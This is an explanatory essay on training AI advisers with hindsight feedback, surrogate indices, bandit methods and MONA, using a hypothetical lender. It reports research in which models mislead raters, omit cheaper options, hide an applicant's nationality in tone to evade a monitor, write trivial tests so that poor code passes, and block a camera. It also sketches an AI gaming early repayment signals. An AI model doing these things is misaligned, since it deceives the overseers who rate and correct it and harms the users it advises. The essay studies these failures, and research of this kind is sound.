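The researchers used two training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a reward model, as described at the start. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

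| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost as satisfied as the scale allows. But at least 71% of them must have bought something without the feature they needed, because only that result scores below zero, and they would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback raised the average score to 0.18, which made the average purchase worth making. That is still far below the 1 that a perfect adviser would score whenever a suitable product was on offer.

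In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 TV as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the data didn't specify that TV's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended the one at $1,438.

The third row matters because many developers have no better simulator than the model they are training. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the model ten times its size, but most of the benefit remained. This supports the claim that a simulator should be independent of the advice even if it can't be very accurate.

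The habits the chatbots learned while advising shoppers also carried over to other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B scored an average of 0.44 for avoiding made-up facts. Training on immediate feedback lowered this to 0.43, and training on hindsight feedback raised it to 0.50. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which also tests for made-up facts, the model scored 0.57 originally, 0.50 after immediate feedback and 0.58 after hindsight feedback. The gains from hindsight are mostly small, but training on immediate feedback seems to have made the model somewhat less truthful outside shopping.

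Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person used one version as a chatbot in one of ten shopping scenarios, decided whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

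| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most worrying because a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, or slightly preferred the one that most buyers regretted listening to.

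The differences in judgements made after the outcome was known are too large to be chance in this sample, but the study was narrow. The 200 participants saw only ten scenarios between them, all about shopping, so the results are better evidence about those scenarios than about advice in general. The researchers told participants which preferences to assume, and nobody paid for a TV or had to live with it. The task took about five minutes.

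All the feedback in training also came from a language model, not from people. To check that the model was a fair substitute, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people, and the model agreed with the majority on every one. That result is still consistent with the model disagreeing with the majority in up to about 26% of scenarios, by the rule used earlier for samples without errors.

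The models are also old. Llama 2 was three years old by the time Liang and colleagues (2026) published the final version in the July 2026 *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A more capable model might be better at misleading raters, but it might also be a better simulator, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Liang and colleagues report a failure that is directly relevant to the lender. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. A rater who learns only that the purchase met the requirement has no reason to complain, so training can reward the omission. Partial observation is therefore a problem after the outcome as well as before it.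 Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with "oracle hindsight", in which the rater gets all the outcome information, but this is rarely possible outside a simulation. For example, a borrower who repays a loan at 18% interest may never find out that she qualified for one at 12%.

### Tests with real users

Several later projects use hindsight in training, but none went back to people months after they took an AI's advice and trained a model on how the advice had turned out.

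Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained a model using the next message that a real user sent after its answer, so no rater had to label anything. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The researchers show the model this complaint along with the original question and measure the probability it now gives each word of its first answer. If the probability of a word falls from 60% to 15%, training makes that word less likely in future, in proportion to the logarithm of 0.15/0.60. If the probability rises, training makes the word more likely.

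Four models were trained on about 14,000 conversations. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Qwen3-4B's score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

Some of these follow-up messages report real outcomes, such as an error when the user runs the AI's code. But a user who has just received bad financial advice that sounds good will probably say thank you. The method learns from what users know shortly after they get an answer, and AlpacaEval also judges answers immediately, so neither the training nor the test would reveal advice that goes wrong a year later.

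*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. A teacher model reassesses each of the agent's actions using what happened afterwards, and the agent then learns to match the teacher without that information. The feedback comes from the agent's environment, so no person judges whether the result was good.

Other researchers have continued to use simulation. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) projects the long-term consequences of a model's answers and uses them to refine its training. It reports an average win rate of over 70% against the best competing method on safety tests. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) presented its model with 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Training in simulation more than halved how often the model underestimated the urgency of a patient's condition, but the model still failed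 when patients hid an acute risk behind harmless complaints. The study does not establish whether such training would improve the relationship between clinician and patient, which develops over many sessions.

The best evidence that real people change their minds comes from a study that involved no training. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average.

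Anthropic reports that users tend to rate these exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them, and The Decoder adds that approval then dropped below average. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

This is what Liang and colleagues' theory predicts, and it comes from real conversations with real consequences. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, so the people who acted on the advice may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers could also detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it.

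The same study also shows that a later rating doesn't correct an earlier one if the person cannot recognise what went wrong. In another 50 or so cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still believed the theory afterwards and expressed no regret. If a developer had asked them to rate the advice after the outcome, they would presumably have rated it highly.

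Sometimes a measurement of the outcome matters more than the person's opinion of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with its users with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank from session to session, and the AI didn't improve their psychosocial health. A developer who trained on mood after the first session would choose the wrong version for anyone who cares about long-term health.

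A direct test with real outcomes seems feasible. *Tailored to you* (Luettgau et al., 2026) found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, so a developer could ask such people a few months later how things had gone. The lender already records repayments, so it could go further. It could train one model on ratings its analysts gave before the outcome and another on ratings they gave after 12 months, then assign new applications to the two models at random and compare the results. The experiment would take more than two years, which may be why researchers prefer simulations.

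### Why hindsight can help in training and mislead in a single review

Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias showed that people judge a decision unfairly once they know how it turned out. RLHS tells raters the outcome, but the method is still sound because developers and reviewers need different things from a rating.

Once a reviewer has read the file, the borrower's luck can only mislead her, because she is judging a single recommendation. A developer wants to know how well a kind of recommendation works on average, and luck can cancel out over many loans. Suppose 20 loans each have a 5% risk of default, and one defaults. In training, the default counts $1,500 against approving such loans, but the 19 repaid loans count $4,560 in favour, so the model learns to keep approving them. A reviewer who sees only the file for the defaulted loan has no repaid loans to weigh against it.

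A simulator makes this easier because it can draw many outcomes for the same application, while each real borrower has only one. The hindsight value is defined as an average over such draws.

Luck cancels out only if the developer trains on a representative mix of outcomes. A model trained only on loans that reviewers examined after a default would learn to refuse nearly every applicant.

Consistent bias doesn't cancel out. Suppose defaults upset raters so much that they score each one as if it had cost $3,000. The lender breaks even at a default risk of about 14%, but a model trained on these ratings would reject applicants whose risk is above about 7%. It would refuse applicants with a 9% risk, who earn the lender $83 each on average. Collecting more ratings would make the model's estimates more precise without correcting the cutoff.

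The form of the question put to the rater also matters. Suppose she sees one simulated outcome at a time for the applicant with a 20% risk, and says whether approving or refusing was better. In four cases out of five the borrower repays, so she compares $240 with $0 and prefers approval 92% of the time. When the borrower defaults, she almost never prefers approval. Approval therefore wins about 73% of all comparisons, and the reward model scores it one point above refusal. Training on these scores teaches the model to make loans that lose an average of $108 each, even though the simulated outcomes were accurate.

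This happens because a comparison records which option did better but barely reflects by how much, so one large loss can't outweigh four small gains. The developer could instead ask raters for an amount in dollars. Or it could show them 100 simulated outcomes together, with 80 repayments and 20 defaults, and raters would then prefer refusal about 75% of the time. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because luck plays almost no part in whether a TV has 8K resolution. The outcomes of loans, medical treatments and bail decisions depend heavily on luck, so hindsight training needs to be tested in those areas before anyone relies on it there.

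The blind procedure described earlier already gives the lender a fair rating of each recommendation. The lender should train the model on the outcome itself, scored by what it cost or earned everyone involved, and not on the second rating, which the reviewer gives after she learns the outcome. If she notices a late salary payment only in the files of people who defaulted, and marks the AI down each time for missing it, a model trained on her ratings will learn to refuse people whose employer once paid them four days late.

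## Acting before the outcome arrives

A model that learns only from completed loans is always about a year behind its applicants. The lender can correct the model sooner by predicting how loans will end from how they begin, or have a person approve the AI's work on its merits without waiting for the outcome.

### Predicting defaults from missed payments

Economists face the same delay when they study job training or early schooling, which can take years or decades to affect earnings. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early results into a "surrogate index" that predicts the late result. The lender could build one from missed payments.

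1. It looks at old loans that have ended and works out how often borrowers defaulted after missing no payments in months 1 to 3, one payment, or more.
2. It tries a new version of its AI on a random half of a month's applications. Suppose each version leads to 3,000 loans.
3. Three months later, it counts the missed payments under each version and applies the old default rates.

| Payments missed in months 1–3 | Default rate among old loans | Loans under current version | Loans under new version |
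|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2,700 | 2,610 |
| One | 20% | 210 | 270 |
| Two or three | 60% | 90 | 120 |
| Predicted defaults | | 150 (5.0%) | 178 (5.9%) |

The new version looks worse. If it handled all 6,000 loans in a month, the extra defaults would cost the lender about $98,000. The lender knows this nine months early.

The index can also be more precise than the outcome it predicts. Chance decides which of the borrowers who miss two payments go on to default, and the index removes this randomness by assigning each of them the average default rate of 60%. If the old default rates are treated as exact, the gap between the two versions on the index is about 3.2 times its standard error. If the lender waited a year and counted 150 defaults against 178, the gap would be only 1.6 times its standard error, which chance could easily explain. In a job-training experiment in California, Athey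 and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters could have replaced nine years of results, with standard errors 35% smaller.

All this assumes that the early signals capture the whole effect of the AI version on defaults. Among borrowers who have missed the same number of payments, the chance of default must be the same whichever version recommended the loan. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions: the two groups in the trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures, and the link between early signals and outcomes must be the same for new loans as for old ones.

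### How the link breaks

Suppose the lender starts sending text reminders. Some borrowers who miss one payment are short of money, and others simply forgot. The reminders help the forgetful ones, so 100 borrowers in 3,000 miss one payment instead of 210. The index predicts about 20 fewer defaults, but defaults may not fall at all, because the forgetful borrowers were going to repay anyway. Missed payments and defaults were related mainly because a shortage of money causes both.

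The damage is worse when someone optimises for the signal. Suppose the AI also recommends repayment plans, and the developer trains it to keep the predicted default rate low. A $2,000 loan with $240 in interest normally costs $187 a month. The AI learns to recommend payments of $50 for the first three months and $232 after that. Almost everyone can pay $50, so the predicted default rate falls to 2.6%, and the lender expects to earn $195 a loan instead of $153. Once the larger payments begin, 8% of borrowers default, and the lender earns only $101 a loan. The AI could get a similar result by favouring applicants whose temporary jobs end in month five.

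*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same reversal, known as the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement with a service but reduces long-term retention. Most of the 26 experts at a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, didn't consider reversals a common problem. The exceptions they gave often involved the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the rankings shown to a random group of users, whose activity was higher by most measures after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

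The experts often found it hard to improve on the simplest signal, an early reading of the outcome itself. An early reading is less useful to the lender because few borrowers default in the first three months, and the experts warned that early readings work poorly for rare, one-off events. They also trusted signals learned from experiments more than those learned from ordinary records, but few companies have run enough long experiments to learn such signals.

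Even a good index can miss many useful changes. According to Sigerson and colleagues, launch decisions made at Netflix after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) also reports that 79% of the changes selected using the index deserved a launch on the two-month results, and that these made up 65% of all the changes that deserved one. These figures imply that only about 19 of the 200 changes were worth launching, so a manager who never launched anything would have been right about 90% of the time. A manager using the index would have launched about 12 of the 19, missed seven and launched three others by mistake.

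It seems better to optimise for a prediction of the late outcome than for the early signal. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index closely tracked effects on revenue over 18 months, while a policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. But the repayment-plan example shows that a prediction can fail too, so the lender should keep comparing the index's predictions with actual outcomes as each month's loans end.

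### Updating a belief as results arrive

The lender can use signals as they arrive instead of choosing a single moment to read them. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed for Spotify that uses each partial result as it comes in. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing 60 days later, but nobody has 60 days of data on a new show. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, because the learner gets results only for the options it tries.

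The method starts with an estimate of each show's listening on each of the 60 days, with a margin of uncertainty. It uses data from older shows to estimate how listening on one day relates to listening on another. When the figures for day two arrive, a Bayesian filter revises the estimate for day two and, through those relationships, the estimates for every later day. To choose a recommendation, the method draws one plausible value for each show, based on its current estimate and uncertainty, and picks the show with the highest value. This technique is called Thompson sampling. It sometimes recommends a show with a mediocre but uncertain estimate, which provides more data about that show.

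The lender could use the same approach for a new kind of applicant, such as drivers for a delivery app that has just launched. Suppose past experience suggests a default rate of about 8% for new groups, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lender makes 400 loans to the drivers, and the filter combines this prior estimate with an estimate from their payments. It weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its standard deviation.

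| Time since the loans | Default rate suggested by the drivers' payments | Updated belief | Share of new applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No data | 8% ± 4 | 93% |
| 1 month | 20% ± 8 | 10.4% ± 3.6 | 83% |
| 3 months | 20% ± 4 | 14% ± 2.8 | 47% |
| 12 months | 20% ± 2 | 17.6% ± 1.8 | 2% |

For the last column, the lender draws a plausible default rate for each application and approves the loan if the rate is below the break-even point of about 14%. After three months it approves fewer than half of drivers, while a lender that waited for final results would approve 93% all year. It still makes enough loans to find out whether the early signs were misleading.

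Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit of such signals by what they call the value of progressive feedback. With normally distributed beliefs, it is half the natural logarithm of the variance without the early results divided by the variance with them. For the drivers after three months, the variance has fallen from 16 to 8, so the value is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Their bound on regret is therefore multiplied by e^−0.35, or about 0.71. If missed payments predicted defaults perfectly, the factor would be 0.45, as if there were no delay. If they predicted nothing, the factor would be 1, and using them would be no better than waiting.

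### The podcast experiment

Zhang and colleagues first ran simulations with real listening records for 200 shows. The impatient method did only slightly worse than an imaginary one given all 60 days of data at once. A method that relied only on whether listeners came back on the second day kept making serious mistakes, even after the patient method had started to learn from full results. When the researchers replaced what the impatient method had learned from older shows with an uninformative starting point, it lost most of its advantage and did about as well as waiting. The lender would therefore need records of many completed loans before it could use the method, and missed payments would have to relate to defaults among its drivers much as they did in earlier groups.

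Spotify then tested the filter in a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. Both groups saw a row of podcasts they hadn't tried, ranked by the chance that a user would start a show multiplied by the number of days they were then expected to listen. For the control group, Spotify estimated the listening days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, so every newer show got the same default value. For the other group, the filter estimated the listening days from partial results.

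For recently released shows, users in the second group were nearly 30% more likely to start a podcast each time one appeared on their screen. Days and minutes of listening over the next 60 days rose by more than 50% per appearance. Across all shows, active days rose by 7% and minutes by over 10%, while the number of podcasts that people started fell slightly. Spotify later adopted the method for its podcast recommendations.

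These are large gains, but the comparison was with a system that had no information about how well new shows kept their listeners. Spotify also ranked shows by the filter's best guess and did no deliberate exploration, so the experiment is better evidence for the filter than for the full bandit method. Recommending a podcast that nobody finishes also does much less harm than approving a loan the borrower can't repay.

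### When conditions change as fast as outcomes arrive

A long delay matters most when conditions are changing. Suppose a town's main employer hires and lays off workers in alternate years, so the risk of default alternates between 4% and 20%. A lender that always knows last year's rate and acts on it will approve everyone in the bad years, losing $108 a loan, and refuse everyone in the good years, when it could have earned $170 a loan. It loses $54 per application on average. If it had ignored the results and approved everyone every year, it would have earned $31 per application.

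More data wouldn't help, because the lender already learns each year's rate perfectly, but too late. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* makes the general point that if conditions change about as quickly as outcomes arrive, the outcomes are already obsolete and nothing can be learned from them. Retraining more often doesn't solve this either. *Progressive Horizon Learning* (Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a continuously trained model can't use fresh data if it has to wait for each outcome to mature.

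Early signals can help if their relationship to the outcome stays the same when other conditions change. If the employer lays people off in January, more borrowers will miss payments by March. As long as 60% of those who miss two payments still default, the lender can recalculate the town's risk straight away. But in a recession it may be harder to catch up, and the 60% may become 80%. The lender can't learn that from the early signals and will find out only when the loans end, when the recession may already be over.

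Yi and colleagues partly address this problem by training one model to predict several horizons, such as 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. Each case counts towards a horizon only once its outcome at that horizon is known, so a week-old case can already improve the one-week prediction, which then feeds into the longer ones. The system bases its recommendations on the longest horizon with enough data and adequate accuracy. The lender might rely on first payments at the start, third-month payments later, and defaults after a year.

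### Approving each step on its merits

A person can also judge the AI's work without any signal from the borrower. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train AI agents using such judgments in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The method aims to stop an agent from learning harmful plans that its overseers wouldn't recognise.

Suppose the lender's AI first decides which documents to request and then writes a recommendation, which an analyst rates. If it doesn't ask for recent bank statements, it has no bad news to report, and the analyst rates the recommendation more highly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developer didn't intend. Neither step looks very suspicious by itself.

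In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer trains the AI to maximise the reward for the current step plus the (often discounted) rewards for all later steps. A high rating for the recommendation therefore also encourages the AI to skip the bank statements. Under MONA, the developer trains the AI on each step using only that step's reward, which includes an approver's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The analyst rates the choice of documents before anyone knows what they contain or what the AI will write. A high rating for the recommendation then doesn't encourage the AI to skip documents, even if the analyst never realises why skipping them might raise that rating.

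This differs from supervising steps instead of results. Developers already reward models for each step of a solution, for example in mathematics, but they may still let later rewards influence earlier steps. In the discussion below a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one of the researchers explains that they gave both kinds of agent identical feedback in their main experiments, and that the only difference was whether later rewards influenced earlier steps.

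### What the MONA experiments found

One experiment used fictional loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any mention of it. Gemini then accepted or refused the loan after reading only its own rewrite. The correct answer in the data was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time.

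With ordinary training, the agent's decisions became almost perfect, which is impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and to treat that tone as a reason to refuse. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored about 70%, the highest score possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

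In another experiment, an agent wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, but not for thorough ones. With ordinary training, it wrote trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers had held back.

A third experiment, in a simple grid world, tested settings between the two extremes. An agent had to push one box into a hole but could earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. It was more likely to block the camera when training let it look further ahead. But when the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well.

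The researchers designed these small tests to make cheating possible and easy to detect. The loan and programming tasks had only two steps each. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got much the same result. The model apparently avoided mentioning nationality from the start, so the experiment is better evidence that ordinary training can teach hidden signals than that the monitor caused them.

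In one variation, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approver's opinion of the rewrite with a simulated result. An unchanging copy of the model read the rewrite and made a decision, and they scored it. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone because doing so improved the simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues' recommendation to show raters a simulated outcome, and expect approval in advance to be safer for AI systems much more capable than people, with other methods to deal with cheating in a single step.

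### What approval gives up

MONA doesn't prevent the flattering paragraph about steady employment, because that paragraph misleads the rater in one step. If the lender's AI only issues a single recommendation, MONA is hardly different from the immediate ratings that Liang and colleagues criticise. It becomes useful when the AI gathers documents, writes summaries and proposes repayment plans, because an early step can then distort a later judgement.

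The method also gives up good ideas that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An approver would probably have marked it down. In lending, late salaries might predict defaults, but an AI that depends on approval won't learn to look for them unless it can persuade an analyst that they matter. In early 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

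How much the AI loses depends on how the approver forms her opinion. She could approve only steps that would help her finish the task herself, which is very safe but restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to judge whether a step would help the AI finish. She could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. The AI could then use plans she doesn't understand, but traders who noticed a hidden reference to nationality might bet on a good result without telling her why.

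### Choosing between early signals and approval

The lender's computers already record missed payments, so collecting that data costs almost nothing. Having a person read and approve every file would cost the lender about $150,000 a month. A developer would probably use a language model as the approver for most cases, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and the agent could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

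An AI can game an early signal by changing what happens in the borrower's first three months, as the $50 payments did, and the deception lasts until the loans go bad. It can game approval by making a step look better than it is, which is easier to catch if the steps are small and the analyst can check them against the documents.

They also require different kinds of foresight. With missed payments, nobody has to predict how an individual loan will go, but somebody has to think of the ways a recommendation could affect defaults without affecting early payments. Someone who knows lending would spot the problem with a repayment plan that starts at $50 a month, but might miss a preference for borrowers whose jobs end in month five. With approval, the analyst has to predict whether each step will be useful, and she may have no experience with that kind of case.

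The lender could use the analyst's approval to train the AI's handling of files and reserve missed payments as a warning sign. If the developer never trains the AI on missed payments, the AI has no incentive to manipulate them, so they remain a fairly reliable check on the analyst. If missed payments rise among loans where she approved every step, either conditions have changed or she is approving something she doesn't understand. The lender can then start reading those files nine months before the loans are due to end.

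## Who decides what counts as a good outcome

So far the lender has mostly counted a loan as good if it made money. The methods for reviewing recommendations would work just as well with a different definition of a good loan, but the AI would learn to give different advice.

### From later judgements to an objective

The argument that reviewers' standards set an AI's objective has three steps:

1. A system that people correct using later judgements comes to do what its reviewers would rate highly.
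2. Reviewers apply a measure of success, a time horizon and instructions that somebody else chose.
3. Whoever chose these has therefore largely set the system's objective.

On Arbital, Paul Christiano describes a system under random review as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly". Researchers would more often say that the system tries to solve the underlying problem and that the evaluator supplies useful data. Christiano says both descriptions fit the same technology, but he thinks his is more precise. In the lender's case, the usual description is that the AI learns to find good borrowers, while Christiano would say it learns to make recommendations that the analyst will mark as good. The two differ if her marks are wrong.

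The second step is true of most organisations because reviewers work for somebody. The lender's analyst didn't decide to judge loans after 12 months. If a borrower makes his last payment with money from a payday lender and defaults on that second loan six months later, she records a success. With a two-year horizon, she might record a failure. The 12-month horizon rewards the AI for favouring people who can borrow elsewhere, even though nobody told it to.

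### Repayment, profit or the borrower's welfare

Suppose a default costs a borrower $3,000 in fees, lost credit and distress. A repaid loan is worth $100 to him after interest if he spends it on a holiday, and $1,500 if he spends it on repairing the car he needs to get to work. The lender could score loans in at least three ways: by repayment, with one point for each repaid loan and minus one for each default; by its own profit; or by the borrower's gain.

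| Applicant | Risk of default | Repayment | Lender's profit | Borrower's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a holiday | 4% | Approve (+0.92) | Approve (+$170) | Refuse (−$24) |
| Needs a car for work | 20% | Approve (+0.60) | Refuse (−$108) | Approve (+$600) |
| Needs a car for work | 40% | Approve (+0.20) | Refuse (−$456) | Refuse (−$300) |

A reviewer could use any of these scores and truthfully say that she judged each loan by how it turned out. A lender that scores repayment must also choose between adding up points and measuring the share of its loans that borrowers repay. If it measured the share, the AI would score highest by approving only a handful of the safest applicants.

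The lender's data team would probably choose repayment, because the database already records it. The lender's owners would choose profit. A member-owned credit union might choose the borrower's welfare, and a consumer regulator might want it to. Guerdan and colleagues treat default as a stand-in for "creditworthiness", which nobody can observe directly. Welfare is even harder to observe. The $3,000 and $1,500 above are guesses, and the lender could replace them only by asking borrowers how their lives had gone.

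Judging outcomes by the borrower's welfare also doesn't let the borrower decide. The man who wants a holiday may know the odds and want it anyway. An AI using the welfare measure would turn him down because someone else decided that his holiday was worth only $100.

### When cost stood in for health

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case where the choice of measure affected many seriously ill people. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It didn't use race as an input.

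The researchers had the scores and later records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because Black patients had worse access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

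Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A reviewer who used the same measure after the fact would have missed all of this. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown the algorithm to be well calibrated for both groups.

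The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different measure. Of the patients that the total-cost model ranked in the top 3%, 14.1% were Black. The share was 21.0% for the model that predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the one that predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The models differed much less in predictive performance. The patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1%.

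Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness from the same group would have made it 26.9%.

Counting chronic conditions is an imperfect way to measure health, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Predicting cost had some justification, because the programmes were partly meant to save money, and it was also the convention. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them on how well they predicted cost. The person who sets a system's objective may just be following the rest of the industry.

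### When the model or its reviewers depart from the standard

The measure people choose doesn't fully determine what the AI does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company maintains the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Training can also lag behind the Model Spec and can't cover every case.

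*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the equivalent document for Anthropic's models, gives the example of training a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this wouldn't help the person. It warns that the model could learn the broader lesson that it should protect itself before meeting people's needs. The lender's AI might also learn a lesson its developer didn't choose, such as refusing all self-employed applicants because of a few strict ratings of files with missing payslips.

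Reviewers can also depart from the standard. Liu and colleagues warn that front-line staff who disagree with a reform's goals might ignore the algorithm's advice, and they mention an experiment in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programmes. This evidence concerns people who receive advice, but a reviewer who disagrees with her instructions can ignore them too, and her ratings go into the model.

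Suppose the lender tells its reviewers to score loans by profit, but a quarter of them score by the borrower's welfare without telling the lender. For the applicant with a 20% risk who needs a car, the scores based on profit average −$108 and the scores based on welfare average +$600. The overall average is +$69, so a model trained on it would approve the loan, against the wishes of both the lender and most of its reviewers.

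If the lender instead asks each reviewer whether approving or refusing was better, the dissenters lose. When $100 counts as one point in the RLHF formula, the profit-minded reviewers prefer approval 25% of the time and the others almost always do, so approval wins only 44% of comparisons. The way a developer combines conflicting judgements is therefore also part of the objective. Strong feelings count for more in an average than in comparisons, which mostly reflect how many people prefer each option.

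The word "largely" in the third step seems right when the measure is a column in a database, such as repayment or cost, but more doubtful when the standard is a long document. Lawfare counts seven absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution and at least 14 unranked values that Claude must weigh against one another. Whoever applies a document like this, including the model, has to decide much of the trade-off.

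### Who should choose

The lender, or the supplier that built its model, is the obvious candidate to decide what counts as a good outcome. The lender bears the losses on bad loans, answers to regulators and can quickly change how it measures outcomes. However, the lender's accounts never include the $3,000 that a default costs the borrower.

Few people want to leave such decisions to AI developers. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%, and no group had a majority. The question was about AI in general, and people might answer differently about a bank's choice between profit and repayment.

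Another answer is to let the user decide. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override many default behaviours, within fixed safety limits. This works well when the user is also the person affected by the result, as when somebody asks a chatbot for a recipe. At the lender, the user is the loan officer, but the decision affects the applicant. Claude's constitution distinguishes people whose instructions the model should follow from people whose interests it should only consider, and a loan applicant would usually belong to the second group.

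Applicants currently have little say. As Liu and colleagues point out, people subject to an institution's decisions can only respond, appeal or contest them, although they usually far outnumber the people deciding. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose a rotating panel of affected people and experts to investigate what algorithms do, and name mortgage lending as a field that would benefit. The lender could invite past borrowers and people it refused. They wouldn't agree on everything, because a refused applicant gains from looser standards, while a reliable borrower may pay for them through higher interest.

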